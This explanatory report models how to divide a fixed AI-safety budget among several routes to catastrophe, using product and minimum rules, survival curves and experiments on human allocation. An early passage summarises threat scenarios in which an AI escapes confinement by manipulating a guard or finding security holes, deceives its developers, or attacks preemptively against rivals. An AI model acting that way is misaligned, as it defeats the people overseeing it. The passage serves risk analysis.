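# Dividing AI safety effort among risks that must all be blocked, when returns increase

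## The problem: several routes to catastrophe and one budget

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field deals with catastrophe, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines as harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. The people and money available to prevent catastrophes are limited, and much of the work addresses only one danger. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a bioweapon with an AI's help but does nothing about an AI system that deceives its developers. A foundation, government or company with a fixed budget must therefore decide how much to spend on each danger.

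If any one of the dangers is enough to cause disaster, neglecting one seems reckless, so the natural answer is to give each a share of the budget. But some kinds of work may achieve little until there is enough of it. For example, a DNA screening scheme that covers half the suppliers may only send a determined buyer to the other half. Spreading the budget thinly across work like this might protect nobody. Simple mathematical models help to show when each consideration should carry more weight.

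### Why there may be many routes

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Kaj Sotala argued that several chains of events could each be sufficient for catastrophe, so "it is not enough to simply block one of the pathways". He was answering critics, who often object that arguments for AI risk require every event in one long chain to happen, with the AI escaping from confinement and then gaining power before anyone notices.

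Sotala's example is confinement. Better confinement deals only with escape, which an AI could achieve by manipulating a guard or finding a hole in the security. Its owners might still release it on purpose, because rival firms already let AIs run their businesses or because they wrongly believe it to be safe. Or it might stay confined and still be in charge, if the staff who receive its advice stop checking that advice and find that following it protects them from blame.

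These are ways for an AI to gain autonomy, which is only one step towards a catastrophe. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes whole scenarios. In one, companies and governments gradually hand over functions to AI systems for profit, until they depend on them. In another, many badly aligned and not very capable AIs attack early because each calculates that a rival AI will otherwise act first, and some do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. A policy that slowed the handover of functions in the first scenario would do little to prevent the second.

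*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) lists what has to go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Among other things, a leading organisation needs enough time to build such a system safely, and researchers have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend. The organisation's managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under heavy pressure, and must keep the technology from leaking. If failing to meet any one of these requirements is enough for ruin, each is a separate route to catastrophe. Nate Soares put the probability of ruin above 90%, not counting deliberate misuse.

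Soares had discussed this picture with Alex Lintz, whose three-pillars model reduces it to technical alignment, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination among those able to deploy. Lintz illustrates the model with stories in which two pillars hold up reasonably well and the third fails. In one, a government shuts down every rival project and holds its own system back for a decade, but nobody finds an alignment technique that works, and the project's leader eventually gives in to public pressure and deploys. The model's scoring, however, mostly adds the pillars together. Humanity needs 100 points in total and may collect them as 33, 33 and 34 or as 90, 5 and 5, so long as each pillar gets at least a little. Strength in one pillar can therefore make up for weakness in another, which makes a large difference to someone dividing a budget.

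More recent lists of dangers cover more ground. Boaz Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists five families: catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI, concentration of power in a few hands, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" of many lesser failures adding up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists four pathways, and Chin lists six. Chin also remarks that the categories in this literature seem fairly subjective. This matters because an even split of the budget depends on how many categories there are. Suppose 12 units are split evenly among misuse, loss of control and concentration of power, so that each gets 4. If someone then lists biological and cyber misuse separately, each of the four routes gets 3 units and misuse as a whole gets 6, although the risks are the same.

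All of this rests on argument and scenarios, since nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe by any route. The claim that there are several routes still looks fairly secure, but the claim that they are independent looks much weaker, and the people who draw up the lists mostly reject it. Soares thinks the requirements are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that competition may weaken safeguards and that misuse may involve autonomous systems. Barak adds that work on one danger can make another worse, as when restricting the best models to a few trusted parties hinders misuse but concentrates power. The basic models ignore these links and assume that routes are independent and that effort on one leaves the others unchanged. This keeps the arithmetic simple but is a limitation.

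### Routes, effort and survival curves

A *route* is one way AI could cause a catastrophe. *Effort* is money or skilled labour spent on blocking one route, and it comes from a fixed *budget*. For n routes and a budget B, an *allocation* is a list of nonnegative efforts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ that add up to B. The *even split* gives each route B/n.

The *survival curve* of a route, s(x), is the chance of surviving that route when effort x is spent on it. A route counts as *blocked* when its chance of causing a catastrophe is at or near zero, so s(x) is at or near 1.

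The *floor* is the chance of surviving a route on which no effective work is done. In a comment on Soares's post, titotal objected that the argument assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. In this report's terms, the objection is that Soares set the floor near zero without saying so. The floor matters because the overall chance of survival can't be higher than the chance of surviving any single route. If a neglected route has a floor of 30%, success on the other routes can't raise overall survival above 30%.

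If catastrophe requires a long chain of events, as the critics argue, that also raises the floor. Forecasters call a risk model conjunctive if disaster needs several conditions to hold together, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites Joseph Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI as a conjunctive one. The two kinds of model are compatible, and *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) combines them in a single formula, in which each source of extinction has to get through several layers of defence and humanity has to survive every source. If a route has three layers and each fails half the time, independently of the others, the route ends in catastrophe with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so the chance of surviving it is 87.5%. With three such routes, the chance of surviving them all is 0.875³, or about 67%. A critic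 who points out how many things must go wrong on a given route has therefore given a reason to think its floor is high, but no reason to think there is only one route.

### The minimum rule, the product rule and the sum

A model also needs a rule that turns the separate survival chances into one figure for overall safety.

Under the *minimum rule*, overall safety equals that of the least safe route. The rule comes from the economics of public goods, which everybody enjoys regardless of who paid for them. Jack Hirshleifer introduced it in 1983 as the "weakest-link" case. His later correction, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), writes it as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is the amount of the good that everyone gets. For example, if each household builds one stretch of a sea wall, the lowest stretch determines how well everyone is protected. Hirshleifer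 also shows that the minimum and the ordinary sum are both weighted sums of the contributions, ranked from smallest to largest. If all the weights are 1, the result is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, the result is the minimum. Contributions of 2, 5 and 9 come to 16 under the sum, 2 under the minimum, and 6.75 with weights of 1, ½ and ¼. Hirshleifer's contributors each decide separately what to give, whereas here a single budget holder decides for every route, and the quantities to compare are chances of survival.

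The *product rule* multiplies the survival chances of independent routes:

S = s₁(x₁) × s₂(x₂) × … × sₙ(xₙ)

If the chance of surviving each of three routes to catastrophe is 90%, the overall chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. Under the minimum rule, it would be 90%.

Economists know this form from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). The title refers to the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because that one malfunctioned in the cold. The paper models production as a series of tasks in which workers make mistakes independently and expected output is proportional to the product of their skills. In this model, two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one, and improving one worker is worth more when the others are good. Likewise, raising the chance of surviving one route from 90% to 95% adds 4.05 percentage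 points to overall survival if the other two stand at 90%, but only 1.25 points if they stand at 50%.

The product rule is milder than the minimum rule in one respect, because progress on any route helps, not just progress on the worst one. Which rule fits depends partly on how the routes are connected. If three routes are independent, the product rule's 72.9% is correct. If they all depend on the same thing, such as whether governments are competent, so that a world that fails on one fails on all three, the chance of surviving all of them is 90%, as under the minimum rule. Soares's remark that survival is likelier than the product suggests fits somewhere between these two cases.

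Adding survival probabilities can favour a different project than multiplying them. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two catastrophes, one survived with probability 4% and the other with probability 40%. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The second project adds more percentage points (40 against 5), but the first gives a higher chance of surviving both catastrophes, because 9% × 40% is 3.6% and 4% × 80% is 3.2%. Multiplying is appropriate because a second existential catastrophe matters much less once the first has happened.

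When the risks are small, their sum is close to the total risk. Three independent risks of 1% make a total risk of 2.97%, compared with 3% by addition. Three risks of 10% make a total of 27.1%, compared with 30%, and the gap widens as the risks grow.

### Four shapes of survival curve

How the budget should be divided also depends on how much each further unit of effort raises the chance of survival. Four shapes cover most of the possible relationships between effort and survival. The table shows the chance of surviving one invented route, with a floor of 60%, under each shape.

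| Effort | Diminishing | Linear | Stepped | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 93% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

With *diminishing returns*, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens, as one would expect if people do the easiest and most useful work first. In the table, each unit of effort halves the remaining risk. With a *linear* curve, every unit adds the same amount until the route is blocked.

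A *stepped* curve stays at its minimum, then jumps. The effort at which it jumps, 3 units here, is the *threshold*, and any less effort achieves nothing. An *S-shaped* curve starts slowly, steepens, and levels off near the top. The best-known example is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which Howes notes rises from 0.007 when u is −5 to 0.993 when u is 5. Nearly all the change happens between those points, so the curve can look like a step when plotted over a wide range. Sienicki and Sienicki, who use the logistic function to picture how risk might rise steeply, point out that steep change does not require a true threshold. They also stress that nobody has calibrated their equation against data. Whether real work on AI risk has thresholds is also an empirical question.

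A curve is *concave* if each further unit adds less than the one before. The diminishing column is concave, with gains of 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. A curve is *convex*, or has *increasing returns*, if each further unit adds more than the one before. The S-shaped column is convex at the start, where the first unit adds 2 points and the second adds 18, and concave after that. The terms swap when the curve shows risk instead of survival, because survival is one minus risk. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, for instance, assumes a convex risk function, which is equivalent to a concave survival curve and so describes diminishing returns.

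A *corner solution* is a best allocation that leaves at least one route with no effort, while an interior solution puts some effort into every route. Corner solutions can arise in quite ordinary cases. Suppose there are two routes and two units of effort under the product rule. Route A has a floor of 50% and gains 10 points per unit, while route B has a floor of 99% and gains a tenth of a point per unit. Putting both units on A gives 0.70 × 0.99, or 69.3%. Putting one unit on each gives 0.60 × 0.991, or about 59.5%. The best plan puts no effort into B, because B is already nearly safe and effort there adds very little.

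The choice is less clear when the neglected route is just as dangerous as the funded ones. Suppose three identical routes have the stepped curve from the table, and the budget is six units. An even split puts two units on each route, which is below every threshold. Putting three units on each of two routes leaves nothing for the third, which is enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. The problem is to find which allocation makes overall survival most likely for a given budget, set of survival curves and rule for combining them, and when that allocation is the even split.

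## Why steady returns favour spreading effort, and how people divide it

Suppose three identical routes follow the linear curve from the table above, so each has a floor of 60% and every unit of effort adds ten points. The budget is three units and the product rule applies. One unit on each route gives an overall survival chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3%. Two units on one route and one on another give 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 33.6%, and all three on a single route give 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4%. The even split is best, but it beats the most concentrated one by only 1.9 points.

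Spreading effort wins because overall survival is the product of the chances on each route, so it depends on the proportional gain on each one. Raising one route from 60% to 70% multiplies overall survival by 1.167. The next ten points on that route multiply it by 1.143, and the ten after that by 1.125. Effort on a single route therefore has diminishing returns for overall survival even when every unit adds the same number of points. If the curves also flatten, the case for spreading is much stronger. With the diminishing curve from the same table, the even split gives 0.8³ = 51.2%, while putting three units on one route gives 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 34.2%.

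For any smooth survival curve, a little extra effort on route i raises overall survival, per unit of effort, by

S × sᵢ′(xᵢ) / sᵢ(xᵢ)

where sᵢ′(xᵢ) is the slope of the curve, or how fast effort is raising the chance of surviving that route. A unit of effort is therefore worth most where survival is lowest relative to what effort can add. When returns are steady or diminishing, the best allocation makes the ratio of slope to survival equal on all the routes that get effort, and no higher on any route that gets none. (If returns increase strongly enough, equal ratios can mark the worst allocation instead of the best.)

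### When the routes differ

Real routes differ in how dangerous they are and in how much anyone can do about them. Elga and colleagues found the best allocation for such routes under the product rule, on the assumption that returns are steady. In their model the chance of surviving route i is

sᵢ(xᵢ) = fᵢ + aᵢxᵢ

where fᵢ is the floor, which they call baseline survival, and aᵢ is the route's *addressability*, the amount that one unit of effort adds to the chance of surviving it. They also assume that the whole budget is too small to block even one route, so none of the lines reaches 100%.

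The solution depends on the ratio cᵢ = fᵢ/aᵢ, which they call *complacency*. It is high if a route is already fairly safe, or if effort makes little difference to it. Because fᵢ + aᵢxᵢ equals aᵢ(cᵢ + xᵢ), overall survival is

S = [a₁ × … × aₙ] × [(c₁ + x₁) × … × (cₙ + xₙ)]

Dividing the budget differently changes only the second bracket. Its factors always add up to the budget plus all the complacencies, and positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. We can think of cᵢ as effort that route i has already received. The best plan then raises the routes with the least effort to a common level. A route that starts above that level gets nothing, because its excess can't be moved to other routes.

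To find the level, number the routes in order of complacency, lowest first. If the budget B goes to the first k routes, they all reach

L = (B + c₁ + … + cₖ) / k

and route i gets L − cᵢ. The right k is the largest one for which L is still above cₖ, because any larger k would mean a zero or negative amount of effort on some route. Elga and colleagues give the same result in the form

xᵢ = B/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

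where c̄ is the average complacency of the k funded routes. Each funded route gets an equal share of the budget, corrected for how far its complacency lies from the average. If all the routes have the same complacency, the corrections vanish and the answer is the even split.

As an example, three routes P, Q and R have floors of 20%, 40% and 55%. Effort is measured in shares of the budget, so B = 1, and the whole budget would add 40 points to any one route. The complacencies are then 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 for P, 0.40/0.40 = 1 for Q and 0.55/0.40 = 1.375 for R. If all three shared the budget, the level would be (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1.375)/3, or about 1.29. That is below R's 1.375, so R gets nothing. With only P and Q sharing, the level is (1 + 0.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25, so P gets 75% of the budget and Q gets 25%.

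| Allocation | Survive P | Survive Q | Survive R | Survive all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 20% | 40% | 55% | 4.4% |
| Even split | 33.3% | 53.3% | 68.3% | 12.1% |
| All on P | 60% | 40% | 55% | 13.2% |
| 75% on P, 25% on Q | 50% | 50% | 55% | 13.75% |

Even the crude plan of putting the whole budget on the worst route beats the even split here. R would get a share only if the budget grew by more than a quarter, because it would take a quarter more just to bring P and Q up to R's 55%.

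The best plan is a corner solution that gives R nothing, because R starts out safer than P and Q will be after they receive the whole budget. This result doesn't depend on increasing returns. Thresholds can also produce corner solutions, so the fact that a funder ignores a route doesn't show whether it believes in increasing returns.

Differences in addressability can also lead to a corner, where one route gets the whole budget, but the product rule and the minimum rule can disagree about when this is best. Suppose two routes both have a floor of 40%, and the whole budget would add 40 points to the responsive one but only 20 to the stubborn one. Under the product rule, the best plan spends everything on the responsive route, for an overall survival chance of 80% × 40% = 32%. Under the minimum rule, that plan achieves nothing, because the stubborn route is still at 40%. The best plan under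 the minimum rule gives the stubborn route two thirds of the budget, which raises both routes to 53.3%, but this allocation would give only 28.4% under the product rule. Which rule is closer to the truth therefore matters a good deal to someone working on a stubborn problem.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a simpler rule in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. When risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, his "Principle of Proportionality" gives each one resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk. *A Critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord offers no justification for this principle and that its source states it only as a conjecture. The critique also doubts that tractability is so unknown, because biological risks are largely engineering and policy problems that people understand, while nobody has a precise account of how unaligned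 AI would cause a catastrophe.

The principle still does quite well in the worked example. A route's contribution here is the amount by which total risk would fall if that route disappeared. The contributions are 17.6 points for P, 6.6 for Q and 3.6 for R, so the shares are 63%, 24% and 13%. Overall survival is then 13.5%, which is close to the best possible and well above what an even split gives. The principle would be exactly right if the gains from separate routes added up and each doubling of effort on a route removed the same fraction of its contribution. The second condition means strongly diminishing returns, under which every route would get some effort. A funder who suspects that the first units of effort achieve little has no reason to use the principle.

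### When every risk is small

All of this matters much less if every route is already fairly safe. Ord makes this point in an appendix to *The Precipice*, and it came up again when Elga presented the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Vasco, a commenter, noted that the illustration there used disaster chances of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave a 0.0774% chance of survival. Vasco thinks real near-term extinction risks are far lower, and argued that when each risk is 10% or less, the gains from reducing them are nearly additive. Removing a percentage point of risk from any route then adds about a percentage point to the overall chance of survival.

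Elga replied that if the chances of surviving two routes are 90% and 99%, a small improvement on the riskier route raises the overall chance of survival 10% more than the same improvement on the safer one. If the chances are 80% and 99%, the gap is about 24%. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when both chances are above 90%.

Mistakes in allocation also matter less when the risks are small. If the floors are 90%, 93% and 95%, and the whole budget can add 4 percentage points to any one route, overall survival with no effort is 79.5%. The formula puts 87.5% of the budget on the worst route and the rest on the middle one, which raises survival to 83.05%. An even split raises it to 83.00%. The even split therefore loses about 1.5% of the possible gain, compared with 17% in the example of P, Q and R.

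Addressability matters as much as before, although this result is sometimes taken as a reason to relax about priorities. If a given sum of money removes twice as much risk on one route as on another, it adds about twice as much to overall survival. When gains simply add up, steady returns give no reason to spread effort. Vasco concluded that, leaving diminishing returns aside, the whole budget should go wherever a unit of money removes the most risk. Even for identical routes, spreading can have very little advantage. If three routes each have a floor of 96% and each of three units adds one point, the even split gives 91.27% and full concentration gives 91.24%. So when risks are small, even slightly increasing returns can make concentration the better choice.

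How far the objection applies to AI depends on whose risk estimates one accepts. If three independent, equally dangerous routes carried a total risk of 90%, roughly Soares's estimate, the chance of surviving each would be about 46%, and the product rule would have a strong effect. If the total were 10%, the chance of surviving each would be about 96.5%, and Vasco would be right in practice. The objection does not apply to the minimum rule, under which only the least safe route counts, however small the risks are.

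### How people divide a budget

Elga and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether people's allocations match the formula. In the first, they recruited Americans online and analysed the answers of 783 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined directing an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, and divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent risks. Participants saw the chance of each disaster and how far the full $100 million would reduce it. Each completed six tasks from a pool of 120, which the researchers had designed so that the best answers covered the whole range of possible splits.

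Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness with entropy, which for three risks runs from 0, when one risk gets everything, to 1.10, when each gets a third. The average entropy was 0.83 for the best allocations and 1.03 for the participants' allocations. For comparison, a split of 68%, 22% and 10% has an entropy of 0.83, and a split of 50%, 30% and 20% has an entropy of 1.03.

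Some of this evenness may come from averaging. The statistical test compares tasks rather than people, and if the researchers took the entropy of the average answer to each task, the figure overstates how evenly individuals spread their money. For example, if half the participants put everything on one risk and half put everything on another, the average is an even split that nobody chose. The experiment also found a second departure from the formula, which averaging cannot explain as easily.

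Participants rightly gave more money to risks that money could reduce, but they gave too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a rule of thumb to people's answers in which addressability and baseline survival are weighed separately instead of as a ratio. The fitted weight on addressability was 2.39, not far from the 2.98 that best imitates the correct answers, but the weight on baseline survival was only 0.97, compared with 3.63. The rule of thumb tracked people's average allocations better than the formula did, with a correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.74. The researchers also checked whether people were adding the survival chances instead of multiplying them, but someone doing that would put the whole budget on the most addressable risk, which did not match the answers.

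Perhaps people understood the problem but could not do the arithmetic. A second experiment tested two ways of helping them, using the same 120 tasks and new participants. One group of 797 people saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of avoiding disaster. Seeing this factor spared them most of the arithmetic, since a higher factor always means a lower complacency. For P, Q and R the factors would be 3, 2 and about 1.7, which is the right order of priority.

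Neither version helped. The average allocations correlated with those in the first experiment at 0.83 and 0.90, and the formula predicted them less well than before, with a correlation of 0.52 in both groups. The multiplying factors may have confused people, because 59% of those who saw them failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other conditions. One statistical test found no difference in mean allocation between versions, but it could not have found one, because the three shares add up to 100% in every version. A regression that allows for this constraint also found no significant effect of the wording, so the conclusion probably stands.

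Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete allocations, each labelled with the overall risk that would remain, so that nobody has to compare projects one at a time. They did not test this. They also note that their participants were laypeople and that policymakers might do better.

### The worst-first heuristic

Other experiments found that people tend to favour the weakest point. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) studied situations in which success needs two independent events, one less likely than the other. Suppose the chances are 20% and 40%, so the chance of success is 8%. Raising either the 20% to 35% or the 40% to 70% would bring it to 14%, so a rational person should be indifferent. The researchers expected people to prefer the larger improvement, of 30 percentage points rather than 15. Across nine experiments with 3,653 participants,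 most people who had a preference chose to improve the less likely event, even though the improvement was smaller.

In the first experiment, 252 online workers faced lotteries that paid a bonus if two requirements were both met. They could raise the chance of meeting one requirement by typing "ab" a set number of times. The researchers paired the offers so that both offers in a pair required the same work and raised the overall chance of winning by the same amount, to within rounding. Participants accepted 59% of offers to improve the less likely requirement and 49% of offers to improve the more likely one.

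In the next experiment, the researchers added one to four points to the improvement on the more likely requirement, making it the better deal for the same work. The 248 participants still accepted it less often, by five to nine percentage points depending on the size of the bonus.

As in the tasks about existential risk, doing the arithmetic for people did not remove their preference for improving the less likely requirement. When 240 participants saw exactly how much each offer would add to their overall chance of winning, they still accepted offers on the less likely requirement about five percentage points more often. That is half the gap in the first experiment, though the two experiments drew on different groups of people. The preference also appeared when 229 participants had to accept one of two equally damaging reductions, and 59% chose the reduction to the more likely requirement.

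In another experiment, with 840 participants, how the choice was presented did matter. Asked which requirement to improve, 64% chose the less likely one. When the researchers presented the same final odds as a choice between two separate lotteries, participants split 50–50. Lewis and colleagues think that deciding what to fix leads people to look for the worst problem, which then dominates their judgement. This gives some support to showing decision-makers complete allocations, although the choice here involved two requirements and a 50-cent bonus.

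Managers showed the strongest preference. They read about a company that had to finish both the sensors and the navigation software for a self-driving car before a deadline, with the odds described only in words. The researchers used each manager's own estimates of the odds to construct two improvements of equal value, and 87% of the managers chose to help the team that was less likely to finish. However, the researchers had planned to recruit 200 managers, stopped after 110 once they had seen the results, and analysed only 67. Stopping early like this can exaggerate an effect, though one this large is unlikely to disappear.

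A more serious worry is that the researchers excluded many people, mostly for failing questions about the task or answering too fast. In several experiments, the excluded participants slightly favoured the more likely requirement, as if they had picked the bigger number. The preference for the less likely requirement therefore seems to be a mistake made by people who are paying attention, and it remained statistically significant in seven of the nine experiments when everybody was included.

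In Tuck School of Business' *Why Managers May Forgo Small Wins*, Feiler says participants are right to value a one-point gain more on the weaker link, but "use that logic like a sledgehammer". The article warns that policymakers who think this way about threats to human survival, such as pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, may neglect those that look less severe but are easier to reduce.

The two sets of findings appear to conflict. Elga and colleagues found that people give too little weight to a low chance of survival, whereas Lewis and colleagues found that they give it too much. This may be because people try to even out whatever they are asked to adjust. They even out the shares when dividing a budget, which leaves the worst risk underfunded, but even out the chances when choosing a single improvement, which favours the worst risk. Lewis and colleagues consider a preference for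 balanced chances as an alternative to their own explanation. They can't rule it out completely, but it does not explain why people stopped favouring the worst chance when they chose between lotteries. Nobody has yet given the same people both kinds of task.

### The same habits when returns increase

Neither study tested increasing returns. Elga and colleagues told participants that each extra dollar would reduce a risk by the same amount, and Lewis and colleagues offered single improvements of a fixed size. But we can still work out what these habits would lead to when early effort reduces a risk less than later effort does.

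Suppose there are two units of effort to divide between two identical routes, each with the S-shaped curve from the earlier table, on which 0, 1 and 2 units give survival chances of 60%, 62% and 80%. Putting one unit on each route gives an overall chance of 0.62 × 0.62 = 38.4%, while putting both on one route gives 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%. The even split therefore lowers the chance of survival by nearly ten percentage points, compared with only 1.6 in the example of P, Q and R.

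A person who always helps the worst route may end up in the same place. If they spend one unit at a time, the first unit raises one route to 62%. The other route, at 60%, is now the worst, so it gets the second unit, even though that unit would have added 18 points to the first route. Committing both units to one route from the start would have avoided this, so the harm comes from reconsidering after every unit.

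Participants responded sensibly to addressability when the screen gave it as a single number, but the same approach could mislead them here. On this curve, addressability has no single value, because what a unit adds depends on how many came before it. Anyone who judged the route by a small pilot project would conclude that money hardly helps.

These habits do no harm if the budget is large enough. With four units, helping the worst route each time puts two units on each route and gives 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%, which beats the 58.8% from spending all four on one. The habits do the most damage when the worst route has a threshold higher than the whole budget, because a person who keeps funding that route will use up the budget without any gain.

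## When increasing returns overturn the even split

The S-shaped curve in the last example favours concentration when the budget is two units and spreading when it is four. Increasing returns at the start of the curve are part of the reason it can favour concentration, but they are not enough on their own. Suppose there are two identical routes to catastrophe, and x units of effort on either one give a (x/10)² chance of surviving it. The first unit adds one percentage point and the tenth adds 19, so returns increase throughout. Yet with ten units, the even split gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, while putting everything into one route gives 1 × 0 = 0%, because the neglected route is certain to cause a catastrophe.

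Concentrating effort on one route is better than an even split only if returns increase fast enough to make up for leaving another route weakly defended. For identical routes, we can calculate how fast they must increase.

### The test for identical routes

Taking logarithms turns the product rule into a sum:

ln S = ln s(x₁) + ln s(x₂) + … + ln s(xₙ)

Because ln S increases with S, the allocation that maximizes ln S also maximizes S. We can therefore solve the problem by adding up gains, as long as we measure them on the curve ln s instead of s.

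The even split is best at every budget if and only if ln s is concave. If ln s is concave, the average of its values at the n routes' effort levels can't be higher than its value at the average effort, B/n, so no allocation can beat the even split. If ln s is not concave, there are two effort levels, u and v, at which the average of ln s is higher than its value halfway between them. Two routes that share a budget of u + v then do better with u on one and v on the other than with equal amounts.

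The second derivative of ln s is [s''s − (s')²]/s², where s'' is the rate at which the slope s' changes. The condition is therefore

s''s ≤ (s')² at every level of effort.

A curve that passes this test is *log-concave*. If the inequality is reversed throughout, the curve is *log-convex*. The standard reference, *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004), lists which common probability distributions have each property and describes how economists use these properties in theories of auctions, job search and monopoly pricing.

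Every positive concave function is log-concave, according to the teaching notes *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (Zou, 2025). Steady or diminishing returns therefore always favour the even split when the routes are identical. Zou also states that a curve is log-concave exactly when the ratio s'/s never rises. The previous section used this ratio of slope to survival to measure the value of a unit of effort.

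Someone who has a few estimates and no formula can apply a rough version of the test by dividing each survival chance by the one before it. In the S-shaped column of the earlier table, the four units multiply the chance of survival by 1.03, 1.29, 1.16 and 1.05. The factor rises from 1.03 to 1.29, so the curve fails the test. In the diminishing column, the factors are 1.33, 1.13, 1.06 and 1.03. They only fall, so that curve passes the rough test.

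On a log-concave curve, a funder who can't reach the even split, perhaps because of existing commitments, can move part of the way towards it without lowering the chance of blocking every risk. *Active Redundancy Allocation Strategy at Component and System Level* (2026), a paper in reliability engineering, proves that a product of identical log-concave functions is *Schur-concave*, which means that it never falls when the amounts become more equal and their total stays the same. The paper applies this to the chances that components fail, but the mathematics is the same.

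### The gain from concentrating and the penalty

To see where the two sides of the inequality come from, start from an even split between two routes and move a small amount of effort, ε, from one to the other. The product of two numbers is the square of their average minus the square of half the gap between them. The move changes both:

- The average survival chance rises by about s''ε²/2 if returns are increasing, because the favoured route gains more than the other loses.
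- The two chances, which were equal, now differ, and half the gap between them is about s'ε.

Overall survival becomes approximately (s + s''ε²/2)² − (s'ε)², so the change is about

ε² × [s''s − (s')²]

The term s''s is the gain from increasing returns, and (s')² is the penalty for leaving one route weaker than the other. The penalty is larger on a steeper curve, because the same shift of effort creates a wider gap between the two routes.

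The same arithmetic works for large moves. In the earlier S-shaped example, concentrating the two units raises the average chance from 62% to 70%, and half the gap between the two chances is 10 points. Overall survival is 0.70² − 0.10² = 48%, compared with 38.4% for the even split, because the higher average more than makes up for the gap.

The table compares four curves for two identical routes and a budget of ten units.

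| Chance of surviving a route | Returns | Even split | All on one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.06x | steady | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% |
| (x/10)² | increasing | 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% | 1 × 0 = 0% |
| 0.2 × 5^(x/10) | increasing | 0.447 × 0.447 = 20% | 1 × 0.2 = 20% |
| 0.2 + 0.8(x/10)² | increasing | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 1 × 0.2 = 20% |

For the straight line, s'' is zero, so there is no gain from increasing returns to offset the penalty. For the curve (x/10)², the gain, s''s, is x²/5000 and the penalty, (s')², is x²/2500, so the penalty is always twice the gain.

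Under the exponential curve, 0.2 × 5^(x/10), concentration does exactly as well as the even split. Each unit multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.17 whichever route gets it, so every way of dividing the ten units gives a 20% chance. Concentration can therefore beat the even split only if returns increase faster than exponentially over at least some range of effort, which is a much stronger requirement than convexity.

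The last curve meets that requirement below five units of effort, where each unit multiplies survival by more than the one before. It has the same squared shape as the second curve but starts at 20% instead of zero.

### Why the floor matters

A higher floor makes concentration more attractive, because neglecting a route costs less. To find out how high it has to be, let q be the floor and suppose each route has the survival curve

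s(x) = q + (1 − q)(x/10)²

With ten units, putting everything on one route blocks it and leaves the other at q, so overall survival is q. Under the even split, each route has a survival chance of q + (1 − q)/4, which equals (1 + 3q)/4. Concentration is better when

q > (1 + 3q)²/16

Multiplying out and rearranging gives 9q² − 10q + 1 < 0, or (9q − 1)(q − 1) < 0. So concentration beats the even split when the floor q is between 1/9 (about 11%) and 1. The advantage is largest at a floor of 5/9, where concentration gives 55.6% and the even split gives 44.4%.

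Perhaps a moderately uneven split could beat both plans. To check, let the two routes get shares of ½ + d and ½ − d of the budget, and write u for d². Overall survival is then

S = q² + q(1 − q)(½ + 2u) + (1 − q)²(¼ − u)²

As a function of u, this is a parabola that opens upwards, so its highest point is always at one end of the range, either the even split (u = 0) or full concentration (u = ¼).

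The 1/9 threshold depends on the squared curve and on a budget just large enough to block one route. With a cubed curve, the threshold falls to 1/49, so full concentration beats the even split once the floor is above about 2%. For a general power a, the threshold is 1/(2ᵃ − 1)². With steady returns (a = 1), the threshold is 1, so concentration never beats the even split.

A smaller budget also favours concentration. With a budget of B units, up to ten, concentrating on one of the two routes is better when (B/10)² is less than 8q/(1 − q). If the floor is 5%, this means budgets below about 6.5 units. At ten units, the even split gives an 8.3% chance of blocking both routes and concentration gives 5%, but at five units the even split gives 1.2% and concentration gives 1.4%. The test therefore has to hold at every level of effort to guarantee that the even split is best at every budget. With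 any floor above zero, the squared curve fails the test at low effort, though the even split may still be better if the budget is large enough.

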